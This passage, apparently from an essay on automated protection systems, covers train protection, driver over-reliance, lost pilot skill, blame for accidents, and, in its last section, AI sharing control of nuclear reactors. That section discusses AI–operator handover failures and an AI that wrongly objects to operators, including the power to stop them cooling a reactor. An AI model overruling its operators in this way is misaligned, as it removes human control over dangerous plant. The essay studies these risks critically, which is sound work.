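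In a later paper, Inagaki argued that drivers are less likely to rely on equipment that acts only in emergencies. They rarely see it work, so they have little reason to trust it. They also gain nothing by leaving the braking to it, because the few seconds it acts for give them no time to do anything else. This was a reply to Japanese regulators, whose fear of over-reliance had led carmakers to limit automatic emergency braking to reducing the damage from a collision. The argument is plausible for a car's emergency brakes but less convincing for PTC, which crews see at work throughout the journey. The FRA already suspects that crews rely on PTC too much at restricted speed.

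Drivers' reliance on a good protection system would have to be extreme to cancel its benefit. If the system stops 199 of every 200 trains whose drivers make a mistake, but is out of service 1 per cent of the time, drivers would have to make about 67 times as many mistakes before the railway was as dangerous as it had been without the system. Two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the time the system is out of service, which is another reason to slow trains down when it fails. The calculation covers only mistakes that the system can correct. If drivers also pay less attention to people on the track or cars on crossings, the system can't prevent the accidents that result.

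### Lost skill

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automation may worsen problems with human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate the routine work and leave people responsible for abnormal conditions, which need more skill. Cook and colleagues add that companies often reduce the number of operators at the same time. When the automation fails, fewer people with less recent practice have to do a harder job.

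Airline pilots have made a similar complaint. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, one participant at an industry discussion said airlines expected crews to handle any malfunction by flying manually, but normally required them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. Woods replied that researchers had been pointing out the loss of skill since 1996.

This is a good argument against automating ordinary control, but it applies much less to protection. A driver under TPWS still drives the whole journey and brakes for every signal. Sheridan and colleagues recommended the same arrangement for PTC, along with a clear alarm when PTC failed and simulator training in driving without it.

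Protection that acts continuously is harder to judge, because pilots who fly with an A330's stall protection get little practice at avoiding a stall without it. The Air France crew needed that skill in 2009.

### Responsibility without power

If the captain is responsible for the flight, a machine that overrules the captain seems to separate responsibility from control. The captain may then have to answer for an action that no pilot chose or could have stopped. Cook and colleagues warn that the operator can become a "scapegoat for poor design".

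Giving the human final authority on paper does not solve this. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a person may understand a situation perfectly and still have too little time to act. It makes little sense to blame that person for an accident merely because the design gave them full authority. Garzón, the driver in the Santiago derailment, went on trial although he had no say in which protection his train carried. Human final authority can also help an organisation avoid blame, because someone at the controls could always, in theory, have prevented the accident.

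People could instead be held responsible for their own decisions. The driver would answer for how they drove, and those who designed, approved and maintained the protection would answer for what it did or failed to do. Inagaki proposes another approach, in which operators agree in advance to automatic actions that may save lives in an emergency. That is reasonable for a fighter pilot who knows the system well, but passengers and people on the ground have not agreed. Agreement also means little when an employee would lose their job by refusing. Holding designers and managers responsible is fairer, though the Santiago case shows how hard that can be.

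### AI as the overruling party

Some engineers now expect AI to share control of reactors. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, treat the handover between AI and operator as the main hazard of such automation. Handovers matter at two of the five levels on their scale, one where the human and the machine share control and one where the machine runs the process under supervision. They found that an operator might take over without understanding the state of the plant, or leave the machine in control after it had developed a fault. They also found that the machine might ask for help too late, or fail to take over from an operator who had collapsed.

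They conclude that AI should support operators' judgement and not replace it, but they assumed from the start that a human would remain involved. They have not yet applied their method to a real plant, and suggest trying it on automated reactor start-up. The weaknesses they list, such as dependence on training data and poor handling of unfamiliar situations, are those of AI built for a single task. More general models adapt better, but engineers would find it even harder to measure how often such a model wrongly objects to an operator's actions, and they cannot calculate *p* without that figure. An AI would therefore be easier to trust with the power to shut down a reactor that has reliable cooling than with the power to stop operators from cooling it.
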